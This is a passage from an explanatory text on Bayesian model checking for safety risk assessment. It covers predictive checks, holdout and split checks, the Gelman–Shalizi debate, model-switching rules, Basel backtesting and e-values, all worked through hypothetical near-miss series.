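A low P(D) is not enough to reject a model, however, because any detailed record is improbable. Even the steady record of ten fours has a probability below one in ten million. The analyst needs to know whether the observed record is unusual compared with others that the model could have produced. Box's overall check adds up the probabilities of all data sets that are no more probable under the model than the observed one. Alternatively, the analyst can choose a summary of the data, such as a total or a trend, and see where its observed value falls among the values that the model predicts. The choice of summary matters because P(D), like the posterior, does not depend on the order of the data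 in Series B.

Statisticians now call Box's method a prior predictive check, because the predictions come from the model before it is fitted to the data. Suppose the assessor of Series B had worked with an earlier system and expected about one near miss per period. An exponential prior with a mean of 1 would express this expectation, giving higher rates steadily less weight. Averaged over this prior, the probability of at least n near misses in ten periods is (10/11)ⁿ. For the observed total of 40, this probability is 2.2%, so the assessor has some reason to doubt the model.

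This result doesn't show whether the prior is too optimistic, the rate isn't constant, or both. Analysts sometimes use the check to test the prior. The Homeland Security Community of Best Practices, a group at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, recommends it to people who test new systems, because earlier knowledge of a system may no longer apply to the current one.

A prior predictive check needs a prior that yields definite predictions. The vague prior used so far for Series B cannot give any record a probability until some data have arrived, because its density integrates to infinity.

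### Posterior predictive checks, step by step

Irwin Guttman proposed in 1967 that analysts compare the data with predictions made after fitting the model, and Donald Rubin gave the method its modern form in 1984. For Series B, a posterior predictive check has four steps:

1. Draw a rate at random from the posterior, which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.63. One draw might be 3.6.
2. Simulate ten Poisson counts at that rate. These form a replicated record, which shows what another ten periods might look like if the model were right.
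3. Calculate a test statistic for the replicated record. A test statistic is the feature on which the analyst wants to compare real and simulated data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the proportion of replicated records in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

The proportion estimates a tail probability, also called a posterior predictive p-value:

p = P( T(Dʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(D) | D )

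D is the real record, Dʳᵉᵖ is a replicated one, and T is the test statistic. If p is close to zero or one, the fitted model rarely produces a value of T like the one observed. p is not the probability that the model is true. Deciding how small p should be before acting on it is a separate question.

The result for Series B depends heavily on the statistic.

| Test statistic | Value in Series B | Typical simulated value | Tail probability |
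|---|---|---|---|
| Average count per period | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Largest count | 10 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the counts divided by their average | 2.1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Share of near misses in the last five periods | 31 of 40 | half | 0.0005 |

The average passes because the analyst fitted the model to it. The largest count is high but not remarkable. The variance gives a weak warning, but it ignores order, so it could not distinguish a rising rate from one that fluctuates. Only the share in the later half relates directly to the trend, and it fails badly.

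The analyst can confirm this last figure without simulation. If the rate is constant, each of the 40 near misses is equally likely to fall in either half of the record, so the chance that at least 31 fall in the second half is the chance of at least 31 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.0003. The simulated figure is slightly higher because the total varies between replicated records, and lopsided splits are more common when the total is small. The coin-toss calculation holds for every constant rate, so the failed check is evidence that the rate changed rather than that it was poorly estimated.

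In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended the method to quantities that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data. For each rate drawn from the posterior, an analyst could measure how far the ten counts in both the real and the replicated record lie from that rate. One such measure is the sum of the squared distances, each divided by the rate. For a rate of 4, this sum is 19 for Series B and averages 10 for replicated records.

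An analyst who picks a statistic after looking at the data can make a fluke look like a failure of the model. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, raise this problem with a textbook example, Simon Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements from 1882. The measurements look roughly normal except for two very low values, and the standard check of a normal model uses the lowest value as its statistic. Covington and Miller suspect the statistic was chosen because of those two values.

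The same suspicion applies to the share of near misses in the later half, since the trend in Series B is easy to see. A simple correction is to multiply the tail probability by the number of statistics the analyst might have tried. With 20 candidates, 0.0005 becomes 0.01, which is still low. Choosing the statistics before the data arrive would avoid the problem. A safety committee can do this easily because it knows in advance that a rising trend would worry it.

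### Why Series A passes

No posterior predictive check can find a fault in Series A. After 50 quiet periods, the posterior predictive probability of another 50 is 51/101, so just over half of the replicated records will be identical to the real one. Whatever statistic the analyst chooses, its simulated value will equal the observed value at least that often, so the observed value can never lie far out in either tail.

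A prior predictive check does little better. Under the uniform prior, the probability of 50 quiet periods in a row is 1/51, or about 2%. An analyst might take this as a sign that the prior conflicts with the data. But the obvious remedy, a prior that favors lower risks, would make the assessor even more confident before the system passes the threshold.

Data from quiet periods below a possible threshold are equally likely whether or not the threshold exists, so no check on those data can reveal it.

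Once the system passes the threshold, a check can reveal the change only after incidents have happened. Suppose the developer runs five more periods and one of them has an incident. Under a constant risk, a single incident has a 5/55 chance, or 9%, of falling in the last five of 55 periods, so many analysts would dismiss it. Two incidents would both fall there with probability 10/1,485, or 0.7%, so they would be strong evidence against a constant risk. Checking works better when the statistic covers near misses or other mild events that become more frequent before serious ones do, as in Series B.

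### The dispute over using the data twice

The average count passes the check in Series B, as it would in any other record, because its tail probability is always exactly one half with the prior used here. If the ten counts had been nine zeros and a 40, the posterior mean would still be 4, and half of the replicated records would have a total of 40 or more.

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to judge the fit. Fitting moves the model towards the data, so the two may look alike even if the model is badly wrong. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger criticized the checks for this reason in 2000, as did James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura.

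The criticism has two parts. First, the tail probabilities are not calibrated. When the model is correct, a calibrated check is equally likely to give any tail probability between 0 and 1, and an analyst who rejects models below 0.05 will reject a correct model 5% of the time. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half instead, even in very large samples, so an analyst cannot interpret 0.2 or 0.05 in the usual way. Second, the checks often fail to detect wrong models, which matters more for false confidence.

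*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) describes an extreme case in which an analyst assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, but they come from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. With the sample average as the test statistic, the tail probability converges to one half as the sample grows, as it would if the data were normal. The check only shows that the fitted mean is close to the sample average, which is true of any data.

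How much this problem weakens a check depends on the statistic. The check is useless if the statistic carries the same information as the fitted parameters, as the average does, but unaffected if the statistic is independent of them. The later half's share of a fixed total worked so well in Series B because it has the same distribution at every rate. But in complicated models, an analyst may struggle to tell how closely a statistic depends on the parameters.

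Gelman defended posterior checks in a 2013 paper, *Two Simple Examples for Understanding Posterior P-Values Whose Distributions Are Far from Uniform*, arguing that a value near one half can be the right answer. A model with a vague prior may predict poorly before fitting and well afterwards, and an analyst who plans to use the fitted model has no reason to reject it for its earlier predictions. On this view, the tail probability describes what replicated data would look like, given the model and the observations, and is not meant to limit false alarms. In Series B, a constant rate of 4 does reproduce the average. But Gelman found the posterior check inappropriate in the second of his two examples, and concluded that its relevance depends on the application.

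Both sides can accept that the fitted model matches the average of Series B but not its trend. However, a committee might read in a report that the model "passed a predictive check" and take this as support for the model, even though the check could not have failed. The committee should therefore ask whether the statistic would have come out differently if the model had been wrong in a way that matters.

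Some proposed repairs adjust the p-value after it has been calculated. Robins and colleagues suggested comparing it with the p-values that the same procedure gives for simulated data, and other statisticians later proposed a similar method. This calibrates the p-value, but as Moran and colleagues show, it does not help detect a wrong model if the original p-value contained no information. For example, if the p-value for the average is always one half, rescaling it cannot reveal a wrong model.

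Bayarri and Berger instead removed the information in the test statistic from the posterior before making predictions. This is often difficult to calculate, and the analyst has to repeat the calculation for every statistic. It can also leave no information for fitting the model. In Series B, the average contains all the data's information about a constant rate, so removing it leaves only the prior predictive check.

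### Holdout checks

A simpler remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior for the first part, simulates new data, and compares them with the held-back part. The model cannot match the held-back data merely by adapting to them, because they had no influence on the fit.

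This makes even the average informative. In the Cauchy example, with 100 measurements in each half and an assumed standard deviation of 1, the averages of the two halves typically differ by about 0.14 under the normal model. With Cauchy data of the same scale, they differ by more than 2 half the time, because one extreme measurement can shift an average a long way. As the sample grows, the probability that the holdout check rejects the normal model approaches one.

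In one experiment, Moran and colleagues compared several checks on the same problem. They simulated 50 observations and fitted a regression with 100 unknown coefficients, so the model could easily fit noise. A narrow prior limited this by keeping the coefficients small, while a wide one let the model fit the 50 observations closely but predict new ones badly. The posterior check and both versions of it with adjusted p-values passed the model however wide the prior was. The holdout check accepted the model under narrow priors and rejected it under wide ones. Box's prior predictive check rejected it only under even wider priors.

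They found the same pattern in a model that sorts the words of *New York Times* articles into topics. They used half of each article to estimate its mixture of topics and the other half to test the result. The posterior check never rejected the model, even with 1,000 topics, while the holdout check began to reject it above 200. But the holdout check did not reject models with very few topics, because their predictions are so vague that real data seldom look extreme by comparison. In a third experiment, the data had curved relationships but the model assumed straight-line ones. The posterior check rejected the model in 12.6% of runs and the holdout check in 63.2%, so even the holdout check missed the fault in more than a third of runs.

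Holding data back makes some faults harder to detect, because each part is smaller than the whole, and it makes the result depend on how the analyst divides the data. It also does not help with Series A, because after the first 25 quiet periods the constant-rate model assigns a probability of 51% to another 25.

### Split checks

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed much the same method and examined how to divide the data. They also found that an earlier version of Moran and colleagues' check was not calibrated. The current version is identical to what Li and Huggins call a single split check.

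A single split check can still miss a fault no matter how much data the analyst collects. In one simulation, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model to counts with an average of 2 and a variance about 200 times the Poisson value. With the average as the test statistic, the posterior check almost never rejected the model. The single split check rejected it about 90% of the time, and more data did not raise this figure. The averages of the two parts usually differed by much more than the model predicted, but about one time in ten they happened to be close.

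Their solution, the divided split check, repeats the test on many pieces of the data. For 5,000 observations, they would use about 64 pieces of 78 observations each. The analyst splits each piece in two, runs a holdout check and records the p-value. If the model is correct, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard test can check this. In the Poisson simulation, the divided split check detected the fault almost every time in large samples. It can also detect data that vary less than the model predicts, which the single split check usually misses.

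However, the divided check needs plenty of data. It did not reject the normal model on Newcomb's 66 measurements, although the single split check, using the standard deviation as the statistic, rejected the model decisively. The divided check would be no use for the ten counts in Series B.

When data arrive over time, how they are split matters as much as the statistic. Li and Huggins used records of 327,346 flights that left New York City in 2013. They modeled how long flights were delayed beyond 15 minutes, using the month, the day of the week and the distance. Their statistic was the inverse of the average delay.

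| Check | p-value |
|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | 0.132 |
| Single split, with both parts spread over the year | 0.626 |
| Single split, fitted to earlier flights and tested on later ones | 0.000 |
| Divided split, with both parts spread over the year | 0.000 |

An analyst who ran only one of the first two checks would have accepted the model, but testing it on later flights showed that it did not predict the future well. Li and Huggins found a similar contrast in a much more elaborate model of daily US births from 1969 to 1988, with effects for the season, the day of the week and the day of the year. They checked how strongly the number of births on one day was related to the number on days up to a month earlier. The model passed many of these checks when both parts of the data covered the whole period, but failed all except a trivial one when tested on later years.

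Series B behaves in the same way. If the assessor fits the constant-rate model to the odd-numbered periods, which had 17 near misses, and tests it on the even-numbered periods, which had 23, the probability of a total at least that high is 0.17. If the assessor fits it to the first five periods, which had 9 near misses, the model predicts about 9 for the next five, which had 31. The probability of a total at least that high is 0.00015. The total could never fail a posterior check, but it does reveal the problem when the assessor tests the model on later periods. Testing on later periods is the better default because a safety assessment is usually about what a system will do next.

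### Comparing the posterior with a rival version

Held-out data are sometimes hard to obtain. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) discuss seismic tomography, in which geophysicists reconstruct what lies underground from the travel times of seismic waves. The measurements depend strongly on one another, so no subset of them can serve as an independent test, and fitting the model many times would take too much computing.

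Their alternative is to fit the model in two ways and compare the results. Ordinary Bayesian inference favors single values of the unknown quantities that explain all the data. The second method fits a mixture of values, based on how well the whole mixture predicts. As data accumulate, both methods should settle on the right value if there is one. Otherwise, the mixture stays spread out, but the ordinary posterior may become as narrow as it would if the model were correct. In their case study, comparing the two results visually distinguished a correct model from ones that had the sensors in the wrong places.

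Huggins and Miller also compare the posterior with an average of posteriors from new data sets. They create each new data set by drawing observations at random from the original, so that some appear several times and others not at all. In a large sample, if the model is correct and the new data sets are as large as the original, the averaged posterior should have about twice the variance of the ordinary one. A larger ratio means that the ordinary posterior is too confident. For Series B the ratio is about 2.9, a warning that is mild partly because random drawing discards the order of the counts, and with it the trend.

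### Uniform parametrization checks

Covington and Miller wanted a method that uses all the data for fitting, produces calibrated p-values, and doesn't require the analyst to invent a test statistic for every model. They treat each random quantity in a model, including the parameters, as computed from a number between 0 and 1, which they call a u-value. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, u-values below 0.4 could stand for tails and the rest for heads. To simulate the model, a computer would draw each u-value independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

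To check the model, the analyst draws parameters from the posterior and finds u-values that would have produced the observations. If the drawn chance of heads is 60% and a toss came up tails, the analyst picks a u-value at random between 0 and 0.4. If the model is correct, one complete set of these u-values is exactly like a set of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, even in a small sample. The analyst can then apply standard tests to see whether the u-values cluster, depend on their neighbors or change over time.

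A single set of u-values depends partly on chance, so it is better to repeat the procedure for many posterior draws. But the analyst can't treat the draws as independent, because they all come from the same data. Covington and Miller run each test separately on every draw and combine the p-values with a formula designed for dependent results.

One of their experiments resembles Series B, because the fault lies in the order of the observations. They simulated 100 yes-or-no trials, the first of which was equally likely to be yes or no. Each later trial had an 80% probability of copying the one before it, and otherwise was a fresh draw with equal chances. This produced long runs of the same answer. They then fitted a model in which the trials were independent and had the same unknown chance of a yes.

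The test for whether the u-values were evenly spread gave a p-value of 0.74, and the test for an implausible chance of a yes gave 0.58. Both results were right, since neither part of the model was at fault. The test for dependence between neighboring u-values gave a p-value of about 5 in a million, correctly identifying the problem. A posterior predictive check also detected the dependence when its statistic was the number of switches between yes and no. Switches should occur about 10 times in such a series, compared with about 50 in independent trials. But the analyst had to think of counting switches, whereas Covington and Miller would apply the test for dependence to any model.

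In Series B, the u-values would expose the trend. At a rate of 4, a count of 1 gives a u-value between 0.02 and 0.09, a count of 4 gives one between 0.43 and 0.63, and a count of 10 gives one above 0.99. The u-values rise from the first period to the last, except that periods with equal counts can fall in either order. Ten independent random numbers would follow such an order only about twice in a million attempts. In Series A, a quiet period can give nearly any u-value between 0 and 1, so the u-values look random and the model passes again.

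These checks don't always show which part of a model is wrong. When Covington and Miller repeated the experiment with a prior whose mean chance of a yes was only about 2%, all three tests rejected the model. They suggest starting with the prior in such a case, because the fitted chance of a yes was extreme under that prior. An analyst who stopped after correcting the prior would still have a model that treated the trials as independent.

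## What to do when a model fails a check

After a failed check, an assessor knows that the model conflicts with the data but may have no replacement. Bayes' rule never produces this situation, because a hypothesis on the list loses probability only when another gains it. Gelman and Shalizi argue that scientists must be able to reject a model before they have a better one. The five replies published alongside their paper in 2013 all accept that models need checking, but they disagree about what a failed check establishes and what should happen next.

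### The case for rejecting a model without a rival

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone who learns only by Bayes' rule can never come to believe a hypothesis that the prior excludes.
2. The scientist who built the model knows that it is false. However many versions Gelman and Shalizi had thought of in their own work, there were always others that had not occurred to them and that they could not dismiss.
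3. Nobody can write down a model that contains every distribution that might be correct, or work with it if they could.
4. A false model may leave the estimate of interest intact or ruin it, and the posterior does not show which has happened.

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the scientist has to step outside Bayes' rule and compare the model directly with the data. If the two conflict in a way that matters, the scientist should reject the model, even if no alternative exists. Physicists did this at the start of the twentieth century. The orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies had convinced them that Newtonian physics had to be modified before relativity and quantum mechanics offered a replacement. Physicists today also agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are ultimately wrong, since the two contradict each other.

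The main example in the paper comes from Gelman's research on income and voting in American presidential elections. The first model was

log odds of voting Republican = aₛ + b × income

In the first model, each state s has its own baseline aₛ, but income has the same effect, b, everywhere. Income is coded from −2 for the poorest of five groups to 2 for the richest. The researchers plotted each state's survey averages against the fitted curves, and the two did not match. They then gave each state its own income effect, bₛ, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not calculate the probability that either model was true.

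The second model also failed, after the 2008 election, when the researchers tried to estimate voting by ethnic group as well. They then allowed the effect of income to follow a curve. Even so, the second-poorest group in New York seemed, oddly, to support John McCain much more than the groups on either side of it. This pattern was already in the raw data, and a conflict between model and data can be the fault of the data, so Gelman and Shalizi would look at other surveys next.

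In an earlier project on the redrawing of electoral districts, a graph overturned the main conclusion. The researchers had assumed that redistricting shifts the partisan bias of a state legislature by a fixed amount. The graph showed that bias carried over from one election to the next much more strongly where the districts stayed the same. The largest effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party the bias favored, and the original model could not represent this.

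In both projects, the researchers could have used Bayes' rule to compare the two models if the better one had been on their list. The graphs led them to think of that model. In a 2024 blog post comparing model checking with the way science corrects itself, *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics...*, Gelman says he prefers methods whose failures are obvious, and that it is good that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers because they alert the analyst to a problem with the model.

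### Kruschke's wider models

The psychologist John Kruschke agrees that analysts need checks to escape from their initial model, but denies that this requires leaving Bayesian reasoning. In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013), he recommends that an analyst who notices a misfit build a wider model that includes it and then estimate its size. He supports this with two demonstrations on simulated data.

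Kruschke fitted a straight line with normally distributed scatter to 50 points that appeared to follow a slight curve. As a test statistic for curvature, he added the distances of the two end points above the line and subtracted those of the two middle points. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.116, so the straight line passed by the usual standards. He then fitted a wider model with a term for curvature and room for outliers. The estimated curvature was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so a straight line was clearly wrong.

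In the other demonstration, Kruschke studied the plot of the wider model, which had generated the data, and thought he saw a twist in the pattern of outliers. He invented a statistic to capture it and got a p-value of 0.032, which would conventionally count against the model. An analyst can reject a model by inventing statistics until one gives a low p-value, or keep it by stopping at the first high one.

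Kruschke's procedure is a good one whenever the analyst can write down the wider model. It is close to what Gelman and Shalizi did with the voting data, and they also prefer expanding a model to choosing between two fixed ones. But the procedure needs a rival model, which the analyst may not have. A physicist in 1900 could not have estimated the size of a quantum term, and a safety committee that sees near misses rising for reasons nobody understands may be unable to write down a wider model that predicts them any better.

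### The humble Bayesian

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also want to keep Bayesian inference at the center. (Romeijn co-developed open-minded Bayesianism.) They criticize the "overconfident" Bayesian, who sees odds of a million to one for model A over model B and declares A 99.9999% likely to be true. They think the mistake is treating the two models as the only possibilities. A humble Bayesian states only the odds between models, which leaves open whether any of them is right. The humble Bayesian also uses checks to judge whether conclusions drawn inside a model apply to the world. Checks also prompt new models, which the humble Bayesian compares with the old ones in the usual way.

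They have two complaints about Gelman and Shalizi. First, data can never strictly contradict a model that only assigns probabilities, so "falsification" has to mean that the data were very improbable under the model, and Gelman and Shalizi offer no theory of how improbable is enough. Second, Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a device for stabilizing estimates, which need not express anyone's beliefs. If the prior is not a real probability, it is unclear what a p-value calculated from the resulting posterior means. In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi largely grant the second complaint, because someone who will not commit to a prior also loses a chance to refute it.

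The humble Bayesian has a good answer to overconfidence but, like anyone who compares only stated hypotheses, cannot put a probability on an incident. Model checks are therefore needed to judge whether the best model is good enough to act on. Mayo's reply discusses how much a check can show.

### When passing a check counts

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. She calls such a test severe. Gelman and Shalizi adopt this standard, but in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Mayo (2013) doubts that they can apply it, because they do not say how to calculate the probability that a false model would fail. The average of Series B could not have failed its check, so that check had no severity. The quiet record in Series A is only slightly better as a test for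 a threshold, because it had a 95% chance of occurring even if the threshold existed.

Mayo also warns against reading too much into a failure. A low p-value shows a flaw somewhere in the prior or the rest of the model, but it may not be the flaw the analyst had in mind. For example, economists use the Durbin–Watson test to look for dependence between successive errors in a regression. When a model fails the test, some go straight to a model with one particular kind of dependence, although the test had little ability to detect the others. Mayo asks how Gelman and Shalizi ruled out other sources of misfit before they added varying income effects. She recommends a sequence of tests that rest on different assumptions.

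The same caution applies to the failed trend check in Series B. A steadily rising rate would explain the failure, but so would a single jump after the fifth period, heavier use of the system, or staff getting better at reporting near misses. These explanations give very different forecasts for the eleventh period. In *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, Borsboom and Haig (2013) make the related point that Gelman and Shalizi do not explain how to arrive at the next model, and describe this step as reasoning from the misfit to whatever would explain it.

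Gelman and Shalizi concede in their rejoinder that their philosophy does not fully work out either model building or model checking. In particular, they have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to act on, which they call a gap in their practical tools as well. The dispute over whether checks are "really" Bayesian matters little to a committee, which can use Kruschke's method when it has a wider model and Gelman and Shalizi's when it does not. A bigger problem is that none of the participants says how bad a misfit must be before people should stop relying on a model, or what they should rely on in the meantime. An economist and a group of bank regulators have each proposed an answer.

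### Ortoleva's rule

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes someone who follows Bayes' rule until something very improbable happens and then reconsiders which model to use. An earlier version (Ortoleva, 2010) gives the example of an investor who relies on one economic model and updates by Bayes' rule in normal times. After a financial crisis that was very improbable under the model, the investor suspects that the model was wrong from the start and looks for another.

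The rule requires a list of models, a weight ρ for each one and a threshold ε. The person begins with the model with the highest weight and ignores the rest. π(A) is the probability that the model in use gave to some news A.

- If π(A) is above ε, keep the model and update it on A by Bayes' rule.
- If π(A) is ε or lower, go back to the full list, choose the model for which ρ × (its probability for A) is highest, and update that model on A.

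Suppose an assessor gives 99% weight to a model with a 0.1% risk of an incident per period, and 1% to a model in which the system has already passed a threshold and the risk is 30%. The assessor sets ε at 1%. Before any incident, the assessor uses only the first model and puts the risk at 0.1%. Then an incident occurs. Its probability under the first model is below ε, so the assessor compares 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, with 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003. The second product is larger, so the assessor switches to the second model, and the estimated risk jumps to 30%. An ordinary Bayesian who averaged the two models would have gone from 0.4% to about 23%.

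The ordinary Bayesian does better here before the incident, because averaging over the models gives the dangerous one some influence on the estimate. Ortoleva does not claim otherwise, and presents the rule partly as a description of people who find it hard to consider many models at once. When ε is zero, the rule agrees with Bayes' rule on any news that had a positive probability. Its advantage then is that it also covers news to which the model in use gave a probability of zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined.

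Someone who switches models in this way violates Bayes' rule and so becomes open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Weinstein (2012) shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that this loss is small if the switches are rare. Rare switches are therefore worth the risk when they replace a bad model.

The assessor has to choose the new model from the list, so the rule cannot lead to a possibility that nobody has stated. A very low weight can also keep a listed model out of use. If the threshold model had a weight of one in a million, the assessor would return to the list after the incident and choose the old model again.

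The last difficulty is that the assessor has to decide in advance which events to test and over what period. Any detailed record is improbable, so a rule applied to the exact counts in Series B would reject every model. The same rule applied to each review separately might never reject any. Eight results that each had a probability of 0.15 would all pass a 1% threshold, although the probability of eight such results in a row is less than one in a million.

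People seem slow to abandon their models. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, found that when a change of regime is possible, decision makers completely overhaul their old model, but only eventually. An institution that wants its members to switch sooner can specify in its rules what triggers the switch.

### The bank regulators' backtest

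Bank regulators let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses, provided that the model passes regular backtests, which compare its predictions with actual results. The current version of the international standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023.

Each day, the model produces a loss limit that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts how many times its losses broke the limit in the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model would produce 2.5 breaches on average. The consequences depend on the count:

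- With 0 to 4 breaches (the green zone), the bank multiplies its modeled risk by 1.50 to find its capital requirement.
- With 5 to 9 breaches (the amber zone), the multiplier rises with each breach, from 1.70 to 1.92.
- With 10 or more breaches (the red zone), the multiplier is 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model at all.

If the bank cannot calculate its loss or its limit for a day, that day counts as a breach, so missing data cannot help a model pass. The bank counts breaches separately for its actual losses and for the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous day's positions, and takes the higher count. It must also document and explain every breach.

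The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones because no single cutoff would both pass nearly all accurate models and catch nearly all inaccurate ones. The table, calculated from the error rates in the guidance, shows how often a model would fall in each zone if breaches were independent.

| True chance of a breach per day | Green | Amber | Red |
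|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

These figures supply what Mayo found missing in Gelman and Shalizi. A year in the green zone is strong evidence against a breach rate of 5%, which would produce such a year only once in 200 times. It is weak evidence against a rate of 2%, twice the model's stated rate, because a model with that rate would still get a green result 44% of the time.

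The backtest result also determines the response when no better model is available. A supervisor can raise the multiplier without knowing why the model failed, and the increase is sized to roughly restore the intended level of protection. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the limit covers only 98% of days. If losses were normally distributed, the limit would have to be about 14% higher to cover 99%. The multiplier rises by about 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. If a single trading desk has more than 12 breaches in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardized approach, a formula set by regulators that is always available as a fallback.

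In a separate test for what a desk's model leaves out, the bank compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model produces with those from its full pricing systems. If the correlation between the two sets' rankings falls below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk has to use the standardized approach even if it has had no breaches.

The standard takes effect only through national rules, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes its implementation in the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented. The count also looks back only 250 days, so a bank with four evenly spaced breaches every year would stay in the green zone indefinitely. After five years it would have had 20 breaches. An accurate model would average 12.5 and have only about a 3% chance of producing at least 20. The combined results should therefore worry the supervisor, even though each annual review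 would be right to pass the model on that year's evidence.

### Eight mild surprises

A check that adds up evidence across reviews can catch a pattern of small misses. Suppose a committee compares one new result with the model's forecast at each of eight meetings. Each time, the result is worse than expected, and the model gave a probability of 0.15 to a result at least that bad. One such result isn't enough to reject the model, but eight in a row are hard to attribute to chance.

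The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a standard way to combine independent p-values. Multiply them together, or equivalently calculate

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

If the model is right, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, whose average is 2k. For eight p-values of 0.15, X is 30.4, compared with an average of 16. The probability of a value at least that high is 0.016.

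This is much larger than the product of the eight p-values, about 0.0000003, because many other sets of results would give an equally small product. One p-value of 0.0000003 and seven of 1 would do so. Fisher's method treats all these sets as equally surprising, so it is not especially sensitive to a run of small surprises. If the committee instead converted each result to a number of standard deviations above the forecast and added them up, the combined probability would be 0.0017.

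Both calculations assume that the surprises are independent. If eight teams analyzed the same test and each reported 0.15, the evidence would be no stronger than one team's result. Unless the committee decided in advance which direction worried it, it must double the probability to allow for a run in the other direction.

### Why refitting erases the signal

In practice, a committee usually refits its model after every result, which removes each discrepancy before it can add to the next. Suppose each result is above the current forecast with a tail probability of 0.15, or about one standard deviation if the errors are normally distributed. If the committee raises its forecast each time to match the latest result, the eighth result will be more than eight standard deviations above the original forecast, but the committee will never have seen a gap of more than about one.

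Series B shows the same effect with ordinary Bayesian updating. Under the forecast made after five periods, a count of 10 or more had a probability of 0.0002. Four more updates raised the forecast before the count of 10 arrived, and by then the probability was 0.004. Refitting had made the result look less surprising by raising its probability about 20-fold.

The committee should keep refitting, because its forecasts would get even worse if it stopped. It should also keep a permanent record of each forecast as it stood before the result came in, along with the tail probability of that result. If the model is right, the tail probabilities for continuous measurements are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, even though the committee updates by Bayes' rule after each result. Fisher's method therefore still works, although for counts it tends to raise too few alarms.

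In *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi* (2013), the statistician Stephen Senn imagines a trial with 200 patients in which researchers take a first look at the data after 100. Bayes' rule gives the same final posterior whether they update once or twice. But checking each half against its own fitted model may lead to a different verdict from checking all 200 patients together, and Senn asks whether step-by-step checking leads to the right conclusion. Checking forecasts made in advance and combining the results partly answers his question, because it gives the steps a clear joint meaning.

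Senn also points out that analysts understate the uncertainty when they keep a model because it passed a check and then proceed as if it had always been known to be true. Gelman and Shalizi reply that they do not know how much this matters.

A committee that replaces its model should carry its record over to the new one. The combined result then tests the committee's forecasting as a whole. A low probability means that some of the models were wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. If the committee started a new record with each model, it could go through eight models that were each slightly too optimistic without ever failing a check.

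### Checking after every result

Each time a running check tests the data, it has another chance of raising a false alarm. If someone applies a standard test at the 5% level to normally distributed data, retesting all the results so far after each new one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% in ten tests and 37% in a hundred. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

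Statisticians have developed e-values to avoid this. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a model that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model is right. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Someone starts with $1 and bets against the model at odds that are fair according to the model. If the model is right, the bettor should not expect to gain. If the bettor keeps reinvesting the money and ends up with a large sum, the model was probably wrong.

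If the model is right, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 and raising a false alarm, however often the bettor looks and however long the betting goes on. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching $20. If the chance of getting there were above 5%, the bettor would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

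Suppose the committee starts with $1 and, before each of the eight mild surprises, bets half its money at even odds that the result will be above the model's median. A win multiplies its money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The committee has $17.09 after seven surprises and $25.63 after the eighth, which is past the $20 mark. The same bets against Dawid's temperature forecaster, whose medians were too low on 80 of 100 days, would turn $1 into more than $100 million.

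In Series B, the assessor could bet on a rival forecast. Suppose the rival is a Poisson distribution whose average is one and a half times the average count so far. The money doubles if the rival gives the next count twice the probability that the constant-rate model does, and halves if it gives half the probability. The assessor starts betting on the second period, and the table shows the last five periods.

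| Period | Average so far | New count | Tail probability of this count | All counts combined by Fisher's method | Money from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.20 | $11 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | $19 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.048 | 0.06 | $54 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.036 | 0.02 | $184 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.002 | $1,238 |

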